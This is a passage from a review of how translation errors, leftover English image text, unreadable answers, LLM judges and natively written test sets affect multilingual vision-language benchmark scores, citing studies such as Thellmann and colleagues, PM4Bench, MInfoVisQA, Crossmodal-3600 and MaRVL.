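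PaMuk-Bench similarly limits human reviewers by requiring translations to stay faithful to the English text. Suppose the prompt is "a man holding a bat" and the photograph shows a red baseball bat. The reviewer may use the photograph to rule out the animal but may not write "a red bat". The existing relevance judgments are based on the English prompt, so they would count a man with a black bat as a match. If the translation asked for a red bat, a good retrieval model would rank images of black bats low and lose points for it.

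The photograph helps only with the prompts that people reviewed, since the systems that voted on the rest used only text. Gender is a related problem because "a doctor" can be a man or a woman in English, while Arabic, French, Hindi and Romanian often require a choice. Gheorghe and colleagues acknowledge that the machine drafts introduced known gender biases into the dataset. If a caption uses a masculine form and the photograph shows a woman, a retrieval model may reject the right picture because it interprets the grammar correctly.

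### Marking errors with MQM

An acceptance rate treats each translation as simply good or bad. With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that professional translators use, annotators highlight the faulty words and give each error a label and a severity. Accuracy labels cover changes in meaning, such as mistranslations, omissions and additions. Fluency and style labels cover problems such as grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing. A major error changes the meaning or can mislead the reader, and a minor one largely preserves the meaning.

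Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, applied a shortened version of MQM to text-only tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In a Danish mathematics problem, "Tim lives 2 miles away from the school" became "3 km". An annotator would highlight "3 km", label it a mistranslation and mark it as major, because the calculation no longer gives the expected answer. In a Danish science question, a stopping distance became a stopping time. In a Slovenian question about morals, two of the answer options became identical.

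MQM rates a translation error's severity by its effect on meaning, but a model may still be able to answer a question whose meaning has changed. In a Romanian problem about the price of nuts, every pound became a kilogram, which Thellmann and colleagues list among the errors that distort the question. The error changes the facts, but if all the weights change to the same new unit, the total in dollars stays the same and a model can still be marked right.

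Annotators also disagree about what counts as an error. Nine professionals, one per language, marked 225 translated items and found about six faulty passages in each. Of the five automatic annotators, GPT-5.2 came closest to the professionals, with an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 means the marked passages match completely. The other three language models scored between 0.13 and 0.23, and xCOMET-XXL, a program built to find translation errors, scored 0.28. The automatic annotators hardly agreed even on whether a translation contained any error, with a reliability of 0.037 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

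### What an error costs

Thellmann and colleagues then estimated how much an error lowers the chance of a correct answer. They took 651 translated items from three text-only tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and ran eight language models on them and on the English originals. This gave 4,993 answers to translated questions. They fitted the following equation, a logistic regression, to these answers:

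probability of a correct answer = σ(β<sub>T</sub>·T + β<sub>S</sub>·S + β<sub>E</sub>·E + C)

T is 1 if the annotator marked at least one error in the translation and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the English original has a fault, such as a science question with "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". E is 1 if the same model answered the English original correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and the β values are the weights that best fit the data.

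The regression includes E because hard questions cause problems for both the translator and the model. Without E, the regression would attribute failures to translation errors even when they would also have happened in English. The table shows the estimated effect of T in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column uses only the questions that the model answered correctly in English.

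| Who marked the errors | All questions | Questions solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −6.8 (−10.6 to −3.1) | −9.0 (−13.4 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.2) | −9.6 (−14.1 to −5.5) |
| LLaMA-4 | −7.5 (−12.5 to −2.7) | −10.7 (−16.6 to −4.9) |
| Mistral-Large | −5.6 (−9.5 to −1.7) | −6.1 (−10.3 to −1.9) |
| xCOMET-XXL | −4.6 (−9.1 to 0.0) | −6.2 (−10.9 to −1.6) |

When the four language models serve as annotators, a translation error is associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 points. Faults in the English originals are associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. GPT-5.2 found an error in 63% of the cases, so a drop of 6.8 points per case with an error lowers the score on the whole test by about 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points.

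The models answered 73.0% of the English questions and 58.9% of the translated ones correctly, a gap of 14.1 points. By this estimate, translation errors account for about 30% of the gap. The other 10 points or so must have other causes, most likely the models' weaker command of the languages.

### What the regression can establish

The 6-to-8-point figure is a correlation, as Thellmann and colleagues point out. Whether a model answers a question correctly in English only partly captures the question's difficulty. For example, a model might correctly answer both a short question and a 400-word legal case in English. The legal case gives the translator many more chances to make a mistake, but it also gives a model with weak Hungarian many more chances to misunderstand a correct translation. The regression would attribute some of these misunderstandings to translation errors, which makes the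 estimate too large.

The annotators' disagreement probably works in the other direction. If T is often wrong, some bad translations end up in the "no error" group and some good ones in the "error" group, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The five annotators agreed little, yet all produced negative estimates of similar size, which is reassuring. But they could also have produced similar estimates because they all tend to find errors in long and complicated texts. Correcting the errors and running the same models on both versions would show how much of the drop the errors caused.

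The study also found that translation errors lower scores while barely changing the ranking of models. Thellmann and colleagues used the regression to predict each model's accuracy with T set to zero, as if no translation had any errors. The predicted scores were roughly 1 to 4.6 points higher, and the order of the eight models stayed almost the same.

This result follows largely from the form of the equation. All eight models share a single weight for T, β<sub>T</sub>, so in the equation an error multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, which is 0.67 with GPT-5.2's annotations. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly has odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.67 gives 1.56, which is a 61% chance. The same factor lowers a 95% chance to 93%. The better model loses fewer points, and a shared factor cannot change which model ranks higher.

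Real errors may not affect all models equally. A strong model may understand a clumsy phrase that confuses a weak one, while two identical answer options hurt both. A model may also handle translations from its own developer's systems better, which would matter for a test like MEVBench that uses Gemini and GPT models as translators. The regression would need a separate weight for each model to detect such differences. The ranking result is therefore consistent with errors hurting all models about equally, but it is weak evidence for it.

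### From text-only audits to image tests

All the evidence on how much an MQM error lowers a model's score comes from text-only tests, and two earlier studies that Thellmann and colleagues discuss also used text-only tests. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) examined a Spanish translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. Mistranslations lowered GPT-4's accuracy by between 6% and 13%, and up to 60% of its failures were directly due to them. The audit relied on reading a small sample by hand. This gives better evidence than a regression that a mistranslation caused a wrong answer, but a small sample is weak evidence of how common such cases are in other tests and languages.

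The other study, by Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), used machine translation on a much larger scale, with test data for four tasks in 198 languages. Thellmann and colleagues cite it as evidence that machine-translated tests may overestimate what models can do, especially in languages with few resources, although their own study measured the opposite effect. Both effects can occur in the same test, because translation errors make some questions unanswerable while the plain, English-like wording makes others easier. Even with a low error rate, scores on a translated test may not predict scores on native test data.

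The loss could well differ in size for VLMs. The text-only items averaged 57 to 166 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the test, while xGQA's questions average 8.5 words. A short question gives the translator fewer chances to make a mistake, so a smaller share of items should contain one. Each mistake may do more harm, however, because a short question has few other words to reveal the intended meaning. The picture can help, since a model shown a desk may interpret "topo" as the device, or it can make things worse by contradicting the question. The closest thing to an audit of translation errors in image questions is the annotation of 200 Korean questions from xGQA, which covered only questions that retraining had fixed. Swastik R's audit of six Indian languages also concerns image questions, but mostly other faults, such as English text left in the picture.

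Even a rough estimate of the points lost to translation errors helps in interpreting small gaps between languages. On MMMB, Sun and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL scored 80.5% in English, 79.3% in Russian, 78.1% in Portuguese, 74.1% in Arabic and 71.7% in Turkish. If translation errors lowered scores by 4.3 points there too, that would be more than the gap between English and either Russian or Portuguese, and about half of the gap between English and Turkish. The translators who corrected MMMB probably kept the loss well below that. In an uncorrected test set, a gap of 2 or 3 points could come entirely from the translation.

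## Untranslated image text and unreadable answers

Even a perfectly translated question can produce a misleading score if the image still contains English labels or the scoring program fails to recognize a correct answer. Checking the translation would not reveal either problem.

### Eight models in six Indian languages

The audit by Swastik R has figures for both problems. Its 980 questions come from three English tests: 400 from MathVista (mathematics with pictures), 400 from ScienceQA (school science) and 180 from MMMU (college-level subjects). IndicTrans2, a translation system, translated the questions into three Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Bengali and Marathi) and three Dravidian ones (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). The pictures stayed the same in every language.

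All eight models scored lower in every Indian language than in English. In the table, the drop is the cross-lingual gap averaged over the six languages. The last three columns give the percentage of replies in which the scoring program found no answer.

| Model | English score | Drop | Unreadable, English | Unreadable, Indo-Aryan | Unreadable, Dravidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9 | 24.9 | 3.4 | 11.1 | 17.0 |
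| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.4 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 51.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 20.8 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3 | 15.5 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 17.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 42.0 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 54.3 |

Qwen3-VL-30B had the best English score but came fourth in the Indian languages. Every model lost more points in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones, with differences ranging from 0.1 (Gemma) to 13.2 (Aya-Vision).

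### English labels and damaged questions

A text-recognition program found English words in 43.2% of the pictures, mostly short labels such as axis titles. In 29.7% of the items, a word from the English question or its answer options also appears in the picture. Given the English question, a model can find such a word by matching letters, but in Telugu it has to know that the Telugu word and the English label mean the same thing, which makes the question harder. The labels can also help, because a model that understands little of the Telugu question may guess its meaning from the English text in the picture. Swastik R's design can't show which effect is larger.

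Some translated questions no longer matched their images. In one geometry question, the Hindi translation wrote the line label KL as "ke. el." in Hindi letters, a label that does not appear in the figure. Between 7% and 13% of the items lost a Latin label in this way, depending on the language.

A separate set of automatic checks flagged about 24% of the items in each language for changes to numbers, notation or structure. For instance, in all 77 items with a yes-or-no choice, software meant to protect units of measurement mistook the final "s" in "Yes" for a unit, and the Hindi option became "ye s" or the Hindi for "you" followed by a stray "s". The same 194 items were flagged in all six languages, which suggests faults in the software around the translator more than problems with particular languages.

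These checks cannot detect changes in meaning, so Swastik R had a language model compare 300 translated questions with the English originals. The model flagged a major error or an omission in 19% of them (confidence interval 15% to 24%). In one Hindi question, "What is the mean of the numbers?" had become a question about their meaning. Other translations lacked the last sentence, which was often the actual question. Rates ranged from 5% on ScienceQA to 47% on MMMU. No native speaker has confirmed these judgments.

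If every such error turned a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-4o would lose 19% of its 54.5 points, or about 10 points, nearly all of its 11.3-point drop. The real loss is probably much smaller. In Thellmann and colleagues' text-only tests, models were only about 7 percentage points less likely to answer an item correctly if it had a translation error, although their count included minor errors.

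### Answers the program could not read

Of the 980 questions, 762 are multiple-choice and 218 ask for a number. On the multiple-choice questions, the program accepts only a Latin letter, so it misses letters in Indian scripts, the words "yes" and "no", and replies that repeat the text of an option.

Models often change the form of their replies when the language changes. InternVL2.5-8B usually answered English questions with a bare letter but wrote full sentences in the Indian languages. Aya-Vision's replies were 2.5 to 4 times as long in the Indian languages as in English, and the program could not read more than half of its replies in Dravidian languages.

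To see how much this matters, one can score only the readable replies by dividing each score by the share of replies that the program could read. For Aya-Vision this gives:

English: 42.0 / 0.909 = 46.2

Indo-Aryan: 26.8 / 0.781 = 34.3

Dravidian: 13.6 / 0.457 = 29.7

The difference between the two language families shrinks from 13.2 points to about 4.5, and the average drop from English shrinks from 21.9 to about 14. Swastik R also tried giving each unreadable reply a 28.4% chance of being right, the rate expected from guessing, which put the difference between the families at 4.1 points. (The paper's text gives a range of 4.1 to 6.2, but its tables support only 4.1 and 4.5.)

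Both methods involve an assumption about replies that nobody has read. Models may fail to give a clear answer mostly on questions they can't solve, in which case scoring only the readable replies overstates their accuracy. But if Aya-Vision was right in 41% of its unreadable replies, the two families would have equal scores. Reading a sample of those replies would settle the question.

Unreadable answers also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B appear to rely less on pictures in the Indian languages than in English. Without the picture, the model lost 15.5 points in English but only 4.9 to 9.7 in the Indian languages. However, it often refused to answer in English when there was no picture, and the share of unreadable English replies rose from 6.6% to 24.8%. Among readable replies, the English loss was 7.3 points, within the range of 3.8 to 11.2 for the Indian languages.

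### Why the drops are upper bounds

Swastik R calls the measured drops upper bounds on the effect of language for two reasons. First, translation noise lowers only the non-English scores. Second, the answer key for 114 MathVista questions contains the text of the right option instead of its letter, and translation changes that text, sometimes only by a space, as when "6cm" became "6 cm". For the five models that ran on outside companies' servers, the scoring program could give credit for all 114 questions in English but for only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. The other 90 or so questions are 9.2% of the test, so this scoring problem could inflate the drop by as much as 9.2 points.

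Gemma 3-27B, which has the smallest drop, is one of those five models. Nearly all of its 9.8-point drop comes from MathVista, where it lost 24.3 points. It lost 5.4 on MMMU and gained 2.7 on ScienceQA. If Gemma answered half of the affected questions correctly in English, the quirk accounts for nearly half of its drop. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Swastik R estimates that the quirk accounts for at least 5.7 points of the 15.5-point drop.

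The English labels are the exception. If they help models answer the translated questions, the drop would be larger with fully translated pictures, and the measured drop would not be an upper bound. Swastik R raises this possibility and suggests testing it by drawing the translated text into the pictures.

### Drawing the text in another language

Translating the text inside a photograph or a scanned page is difficult, but a program that draws a chart can redraw it with labels in another language. Geigle and colleagues used this method to build SMPQA (Synthetic Multilingual Plot Question Answering), which has charts with labels in 11 languages and 7 scripts. Its questions come from English templates, so only the language of the labels varies. Some questions test whether a model can find a given label, such as "Is the bar with label X the largest?", and guessing gets half of these right. The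 others ask the model to read a label and write it out.

Reading labels was much harder for the models than finding them. Pangea, which had the best xGQA scores outside English in the same study, found labels with an accuracy of 87.2% in English and 72.2% in the other languages. Its accuracy at writing them out was 72.0% in English and 23.8% in the other languages. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 11 points below Pangea on xGQA outside English, but 64.9% at writing out labels in those languages. A good score on translated questions about photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a Korean or Arabic chart.

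SMPQA uses artificial charts and simple questions. PolyChartQA, another 2026 benchmark, applies the method to 16 kinds of chart. According to *MInfoVisQA*, it has 26,151 questions in ten languages, and its developers also translated the labels and redrew each chart from code. They varied the chart and question languages to measure how well models answer questions when the two differ.

*PM4Bench* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the more drastic step of printing the whole question in the image, and compares this with the usual method of giving the model the question as text. The benchmark covers ten languages, including Arabic, Thai, Korean and Serbian. GPT-4o drafted the translations, two native speakers per language independently corrected the drafts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the best of the three versions. On the largest task, which has 1,730 college-level questions, more than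 99% of the versions Claude picked had been corrected by a person.

Printing the question in the image hardly changed scores in English but lowered them a lot in other languages. GPT-4o's score on the college-level questions fell from 39.9% to 38.2% in English and from 37.6% to 24.7% in Arabic. The question and its translation were the same in both arrangements, so the extra loss in Arabic must come from reading the text in the image.

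Gao and colleagues conclude that text recognition is a key factor in the differences between languages. For 10 of the 11 models, the correlation between how well a model read the printed text in a language and how well it answered was above 0.5 in absolute value. But each correlation is based on only ten languages, so it has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The comparison between printed and plain text is stronger evidence.

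Failing to read text in images can also make a model look better than it is. One task in PM4Bench gives a model 500 harmful instructions and scores it by the share that get a harmless reply. InternVL2.5-78B scored 58.8% when it received the Arabic instructions as text and 100% when they were printed in an image. When asked to transcribe the printed Arabic, the model did not get any instruction fully right.

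Gao and colleagues left the English text inside the original figures, so they faced the same problem as Swastik R. To check its effect, they repeated the analysis on the 399 questions whose figures contain no English and reached the same conclusions. This suggests that leftover English labels do not explain the results. But a score of 35% on 399 questions has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so the check could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points.

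### Aligned and mixed languages

*MInfoVisQA* tests the strongest models so far on images redrawn in 24 languages. It began with 128 English seed questions, 87 about charts and 41 about tables. A model rewrote each chart as a program that keeps the text separate from the numbers. Google Translate then translated the labels, questions and answers, and the program redrew the chart in each language.

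The benchmark has two settings. In the aligned setting, the picture, question and answer are in the same language. In the mixed setting, the question and answer stay in English or Chinese while the picture appears in each of the other 23 languages. There are 24 aligned and 46 mixed combinations, and with 128 seeds for each combination, the benchmark has 8,960 test items.

All 25 models did worse when an English question came with a non-English image than when both were in English. The drop ranged from 1.5 points for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 18.4 for ChartVerse-8B, a small model that specializes in charts. GPT-5.6-Luna correctly answered "Winter" for an English chart but answered "Autumn" for the Japanese version with the same data. Wrongly translated answers explain only part of the drop. On questions whose answer needs no translation, such as a number, GPT-6-Astra still lost 3.0 points and MiniMax-M3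 lost 11.2.

Combining the two settings shows where the losses arise. The last column of the table is the average over the 23 aligned languages other than English.

| Model | All in English | English question, other picture | All in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 86.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 82.8 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2 | 54.2 | 64.0 |
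| Chart-R1 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 48.9 |

GPT-6-Astra scores about 4 points lower when the chart is in Japanese instead of English, whether or not the question is also in Japanese. Qwen3.5-397B loses 13 points when only the chart is in Japanese but 3 when the question is too. It apparently copes with Japanese charts and questions, and mainly has trouble connecting an English question to Japanese labels.

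*MInfoVisQA* does not test the opposite mismatch, Indian-language questions about images with English text. But the models in Swastik R's audit are older and weaker than most of those in the table, and if the mismatch lowered their scores by anything like the 10 points that Qwen3.5-397B lost, it could explain a good part of their drops.

Translation errors affect the two settings differently. For example, Google Translate might render the season "Spring" on a chart as the word for a metal coil. In the aligned setting, the question takes its labels from the same list of translations, so the model can still match the two words. In the mixed setting, the English question asks about spring, but even a model that reads the chart perfectly finds only the word for a coil. Part of the drop in scores with English questions may come from mistranslated labels.

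The two reviewers were native Chinese speakers who also knew English. For the other 22 languages, they relied on Gemini and on Google Translate, which had also produced the translations. If Google Translate had mistranslated "Spring" as the word for a coil and then translated that word back as "spring", the reviewers could easily have missed the error. Automatic screening passed only 18% of the items and flagged the rest. The reviewers dismissed some of the flags, had confirmed errors corrected, and eventually accepted all 8,960 items. The team did not count the corrections, so the rate of remaining errors is unknown.

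### What 128 questions can show

Each score for one language in the aligned setting rests on 128 questions, so a single question is worth 0.8 points. For a model that gets 80.4% right, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.804 × 0.196 / 128) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. The 8,960 items do not reduce it much for the average over all languages, because they are the same 128 questions in different languages. The scores measure fairly well how a model does on these charts and tables, but much less well how it would do on others.

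Chance also affects the spread between a model's best and worst languages. In the aligned setting, this spread is 7.8 points for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 20.3 for Kimi-K3, although their averages are equal. If a model were equally good in all 24 languages and each language had its own random 128 questions, chance alone would produce a spread of about 14 points. Much of this noise cancels out because the questions are the same in every language, but Gemini's spread is ten questions, and most of it could still be noise.

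Kimi's spread is large mainly because of Telugu, where it answered 82 of the 128 questions correctly. It answered 97 correctly in Tamil, its next-worst language, and without Telugu its spread would be 8.6 points, close to Gemini's. Gemini answered 99 of the same Telugu questions correctly, so at least about that many must be usable, and bad translations cannot explain Kimi's whole deficit. Kimi is clearly weak in Telugu, but the figures do not show that its accuracy generally varies more across languages than Gemini's.

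Small differences in the mixed setting need the same caution. Gemini's 1.5-point drop is about two questions. The fact that scores fell for all 25 models is better evidence than the size of any one drop.

### Models that judge the answers

The scoring in *MInfoVisQA* avoids the problem of unreadable answers. A program first looks for an exact match with the reference answer. If there is none, GPT-6-Astra decides whether the answer means the same thing. A judge like this can accept an answer in Tamil script, or the German "rot" where the key has "red", as it would in xGQA, whose answers are only in English. More than half of the answers from each of the four models examined went to the judge.

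The team then replaced the judge for those four models. Their overall scores rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and usually fell with Qwen3.8-27B, by up to 2.4 points. The ranking of the four did not change. The comparison covers only overall scores, so it would not reveal a judge that is reliable in English but makes mistakes in Telugu.

MM-JudgeBench, in which VLMs pick the better of two answers, shows how much a judge's accuracy can vary between languages. Laskar and colleagues ran 22 models on its main part, where each pair has a known right choice and guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 was about equally accurate in all 25 languages. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model with public weights, averaged 68.8% but scored only 62.0% in Kazakh. Choosing between two answers in this benchmark is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, so the judge's error rate in MInfoVisQA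 should be much lower.

Some judges also favored an answer because of its position. Reversing the order of each pair changed the accuracy of the InternVL-3.5 models by an average of 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in the other languages. For Gemma 3, the changes were 5.1 and 10.0. Position alone could therefore make scores differ between Thai and English on a benchmark that always shows the reference answer first.

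Judges' own replies can also be unreadable. The models had to give their verdict in a fixed format, and an unreadable verdict counted as wrong. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, scored 49.5% but followed the format only 69.3% of the time. Laskar and colleagues suggest that it generalizes poorly. However, if none of its other replies were readable, it was right in about 71% of the readable ones, which would put it ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B.

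For a second part of the benchmark, about charts, Laskar and colleagues used GPT-5's choices as the answer key instead of human verdicts, so the scores there measure agreement with GPT-5. They compared those choices with the judgments of three people on 300 samples, and at least two of the three agreed with GPT-5 in 93.5% of cases.

The translations of the answers also affected the judges. When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro as translator with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then 58.1%. The researchers conclude that the differences between languages come from the judges because the ranking of the Qwen3-VL models stayed the same, but a stable ranking is weak evidence for that. With Flash-Lite, the variance of Qwen3-VL-2B's scores across languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2, so the differences between languages did depend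 on the translator.

A judge that makes more mistakes in one language can create a cross-lingual gap by itself. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in both English and Telugu. In English, the judge accepts 98% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. In Telugu, it accepts 93% and 5%. The measured scores are then:

English: 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 78.8%

Telugu: 0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 75.4%

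The 3.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge. People who read Telugu would have to mark a sample of the same answers to find a judge's real acceptance rates.

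## Test sets written by native speakers

Having speakers of a language write the test items removes translation noise, but it also changes what the test is about. Take a photograph of a street organ, a large mechanical organ on wheels, in a Dutch shopping street. A test translated from English contains such a picture only if it was in the English test, and then with whatever an English speaker wrote about it. Dutch writers are more likely to choose the picture in the first place, to name the organ, and to ask why the man beside it is shaking a metal tin. (He is collecting coins.)

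### Different descriptions of the same picture

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compares Dutch, German and English descriptions of 1,014 photographs from Flickr30K. Five people per language described each photograph. In one of them, all five Dutch writers recognized a street organ, as did two of the Germans. The Americans who wrote the English descriptions called it a yellow truck, a strange wooden trailer or an "unusual looking vehicle". Even an accurate Dutch translation of that last phrase would be a poor Dutch caption, because the Dutch writers knew what the object was.

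The American writers, in turn, recognized things that the Dutch and German writers did not. One photograph shows a man in the hat and jersey of the Denver Broncos, an American football team. Two of the five Americans identified the team, and three described the scene as tailgating, a party in a stadium parking lot. No Dutch or German writer identified the team, and neither language has a word for tailgating. At least one Dutch writer thought the game was rugby in each of the seven pictures of American football, and at least one American called the game soccer or football in each of the three rugby pictures.

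Van Miltenburg and colleagues picked these examples after looking through all the photographs, so the examples do not show how often such differences occur. The three groups wrote alike in other ways, such as rarely mentioning what was missing from a picture. They did so in 11 Dutch, 20 German and 27 English descriptions out of about 5,000 each. The three languages are also closely related and spoken in fairly similar countries.

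Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, compared what people mention in captions written in 31 languages for the same 3,600 photographs. They machine-translated the captions into English, used a program to find the things named in them, and checked by hand which kinds of thing each photograph contained. Across languages, about two-thirds of captions mentioned a person, an animal or food when the photograph had one, while only 7% mentioned jewelry. Mentions of the sky, plants and mountains varied most between languages. Speakers of neighboring or related languages tended to mention the same things, but the correlations were weak (0.34 for geographic distance and 0.26 for language relatedness).

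Usually only two people per language had captioned each photograph, so a difference between two languages could come from the habits of a few writers. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English and Japanese using far more data, with English captions from COCO and Japanese captions from STAIR Captions. Japanese writers mentioned clothing 2.1 times as often as English writers, and English writers mentioned buildings 1.4 times as often as Japanese writers. Part of this may come from the instructions, because COCO's writers were told to leave out unimportant details and the Japanese writers were not.

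Such differences are large enough to affect a model. In *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training*, Buettner and Kovashka (2024) fine-tuned a multilingual version of CLIP on different kinds of captions for the same photographs. They then tested it on captions that German speakers had written directly from the images. The score is the average of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 for retrieving images from captions and captions from images.

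| Captions used in training | Score on native German captions |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| German, machine-translated from English | 33.4 |
| German, translated from English by professionals | 36.8 |
| German, written from the image | 38.4 |

Buettner and Kovashka attribute the 1.6 points between the last two rows to differences in what English and German speakers notice. Another possible reason is that the same group of German writers wrote both the native training captions and the test captions, so the model could learn their style as well as their choice of details. Translation quality mattered more, since professionals beat the machine translator by 3.4 points. The machine translator was a small open-source system, and a current one would probably trail the professionals by less.

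They also found that the English captions named objects about 50% more often than the German ones. Much of this difference must come from length, since van Miltenburg and colleagues counted an average of 12.5 words in the English descriptions and 8.8 in the German ones. German also joins nouns into single words. A shorter caption with fewer objects gives a retrieval model less information, so a model that knows both languages equally well could still score lower in German than in English.

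### Captions in 36 languages

Berger and Ponti's photographs come from *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022), a set of 3,600 pictures with captions in 36 languages. For most of the languages, the researchers used location data to choose 100 photographs from places where people speak the language. For Hindi, they chose 100 photographs from anywhere in the world, because they had already assigned the pictures from its region to Bengali and Telugu.

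Thapliyal and colleagues wanted captions in one consistent style but without the influence of English wording. To teach the style, they had each writer rate model-generated English captions for a batch of 15 photographs. The writers then saw the same photographs one at a time, without the English captions, and described them in their own language. The researchers judged the batch large enough for writers to forget the exact English wording. For a photograph of vintage cars in a museum, a Spanish writer mentioned the number 42 on one car and a Thai writer mentioned convertibles, and neither detail is in the English captions.

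The makers tested whether an automatic score based on these captions would agree with people about which of two captioning models is better. They trained four models and had people compare the models' captions side by side for 600 of the photographs, in 65 comparisons covering 32 languages. They calculated each model's score on CIDEr, the measure of caption similarity, with the native captions as references. The rank correlation between people's preferences and the difference in the models' CIDEr scores was 0.92. It was only 0.30 when they calculated CIDEr on COCO, with references machine-translated from English.

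This comparison does not isolate the effect of translation, because the COCO references describe COCO's photographs, while people judged captions of the Crossmodal photographs. Thapliyal and colleagues had also chosen 41 of the 65 comparisons because the two versions of CIDEr disagreed or showed little difference between the models, which exaggerates the contrast. In a cleaner test, reported in a footnote, they machine-translated Crossmodal's own English captions into the other languages and used those as references for the same photographs. The resulting scores agreed with human judgment about as well as scores based on the native captions. Translations from German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian and Swahili did equally well and were sometimes slightly better.

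The researchers think this happened because their raters cared more about information than fluency, and CIDEr isn't very sensitive to fluency either. For ranking captioning models, the choice of photographs seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a machine produced the reference text.

Crossmodal-3600 is still useful for retrieval because the photographs are the same in every language. Kim (2026), in *Wontopos Tablet 2*, a company's report on its own retrieval product, also tested open models on 300 of the photographs in 14 languages. One multilingual model did about equally well in the languages it was trained on, but it put the right photograph in its top five for only 5.0% of Telugu captions and 6.0% of Swahili captions, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Unfamiliar pictures cannot explain the drop. Poor captions might explain some of it in Swahili, where Thapliyal and colleagues'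 raters judged 70.0% of sampled captions good or excellent, the lowest share of any language. The share for Telugu was 98.7%, so the model's weak Telugu is the more likely cause there.

### Pictures from the writers' own surroundings

Even in Crossmodal-3600, a program chose the photographs, and tourists may have taken some of them. In MaRVL, native speakers choose the photographs. NLVR2, the English counterpart of MaRVL, takes its pictures from web searches based on the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. Those categories come from WordNet, an English dictionary database, and 147 of the 1,000 in common use are dog breeds.

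Liu and colleagues began with 18 broad fields of everyday life, such as musical instruments. For each language, five native speakers named 5 to 10 things per field that are common where they live. The researchers kept the most popular ones, usually five per field, if at least two people had named them. This left 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth of the concepts have no entry in the English WordNet, including Turkish oil wrestling and dosa, a South Indian pancake.

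Two more native speakers per language then looked for 12 pictures of each concept, and the researchers dropped concepts with fewer than eight usable pictures. A writer saw eight pictures of one concept, randomly grouped into four pairs, and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. Other speakers labeled every pair without seeing the writer's answers, and any disagreement went back to the writer. The test has 5,670 items but only 1,411 different sentences, because each sentence appears with four pairs.

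MaRVL's main result was that model accuracy fell to just above chance in all five languages. To find out why, Liu and colleagues tested the models on English translations of the Mandarin sentences. They also had people translate 250 of NLVR2's English sentences, which make up 1,000 items, into Mandarin. The two experiments separate the effect of the sentence's language from the effect of the test's content. The table gives the accuracy of two multilingual models trained on NLVR2's English items.

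| Model | Content | Sentences in English | Sentences in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| mUNITER | NLVR2 | 72.2 | 56.2 |
| mUNITER | MaRVL, Mandarin part | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| xUNITER | NLVR2 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| xUNITER | MaRVL, Mandarin part | 64.4 | 55.0 |

Changing the language of NLVR2's sentences lowered both models' accuracy by 16 points. Changing the content while keeping the sentences in English lowered it by 10.9 and 8.6 points. With Mandarin sentences, changing the content made almost no difference, because the models understood so little Mandarin that their accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The effect of unfamiliar content is therefore visible only when a model understands the language, and the 2021 zero-shot scores on MaRVL mostly reflect how well the models understood the test languages.

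*M5-VGR*, a later test, uses MaRVL's format for more languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Thai and Zulu, according to *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025).

### Questions that start from local life

Captions and true-or-false statements describe a picture, but VQA also requires someone to decide which questions are worth asking. Three VQA sets written wholly or partly by native speakers get their questions from different sources.

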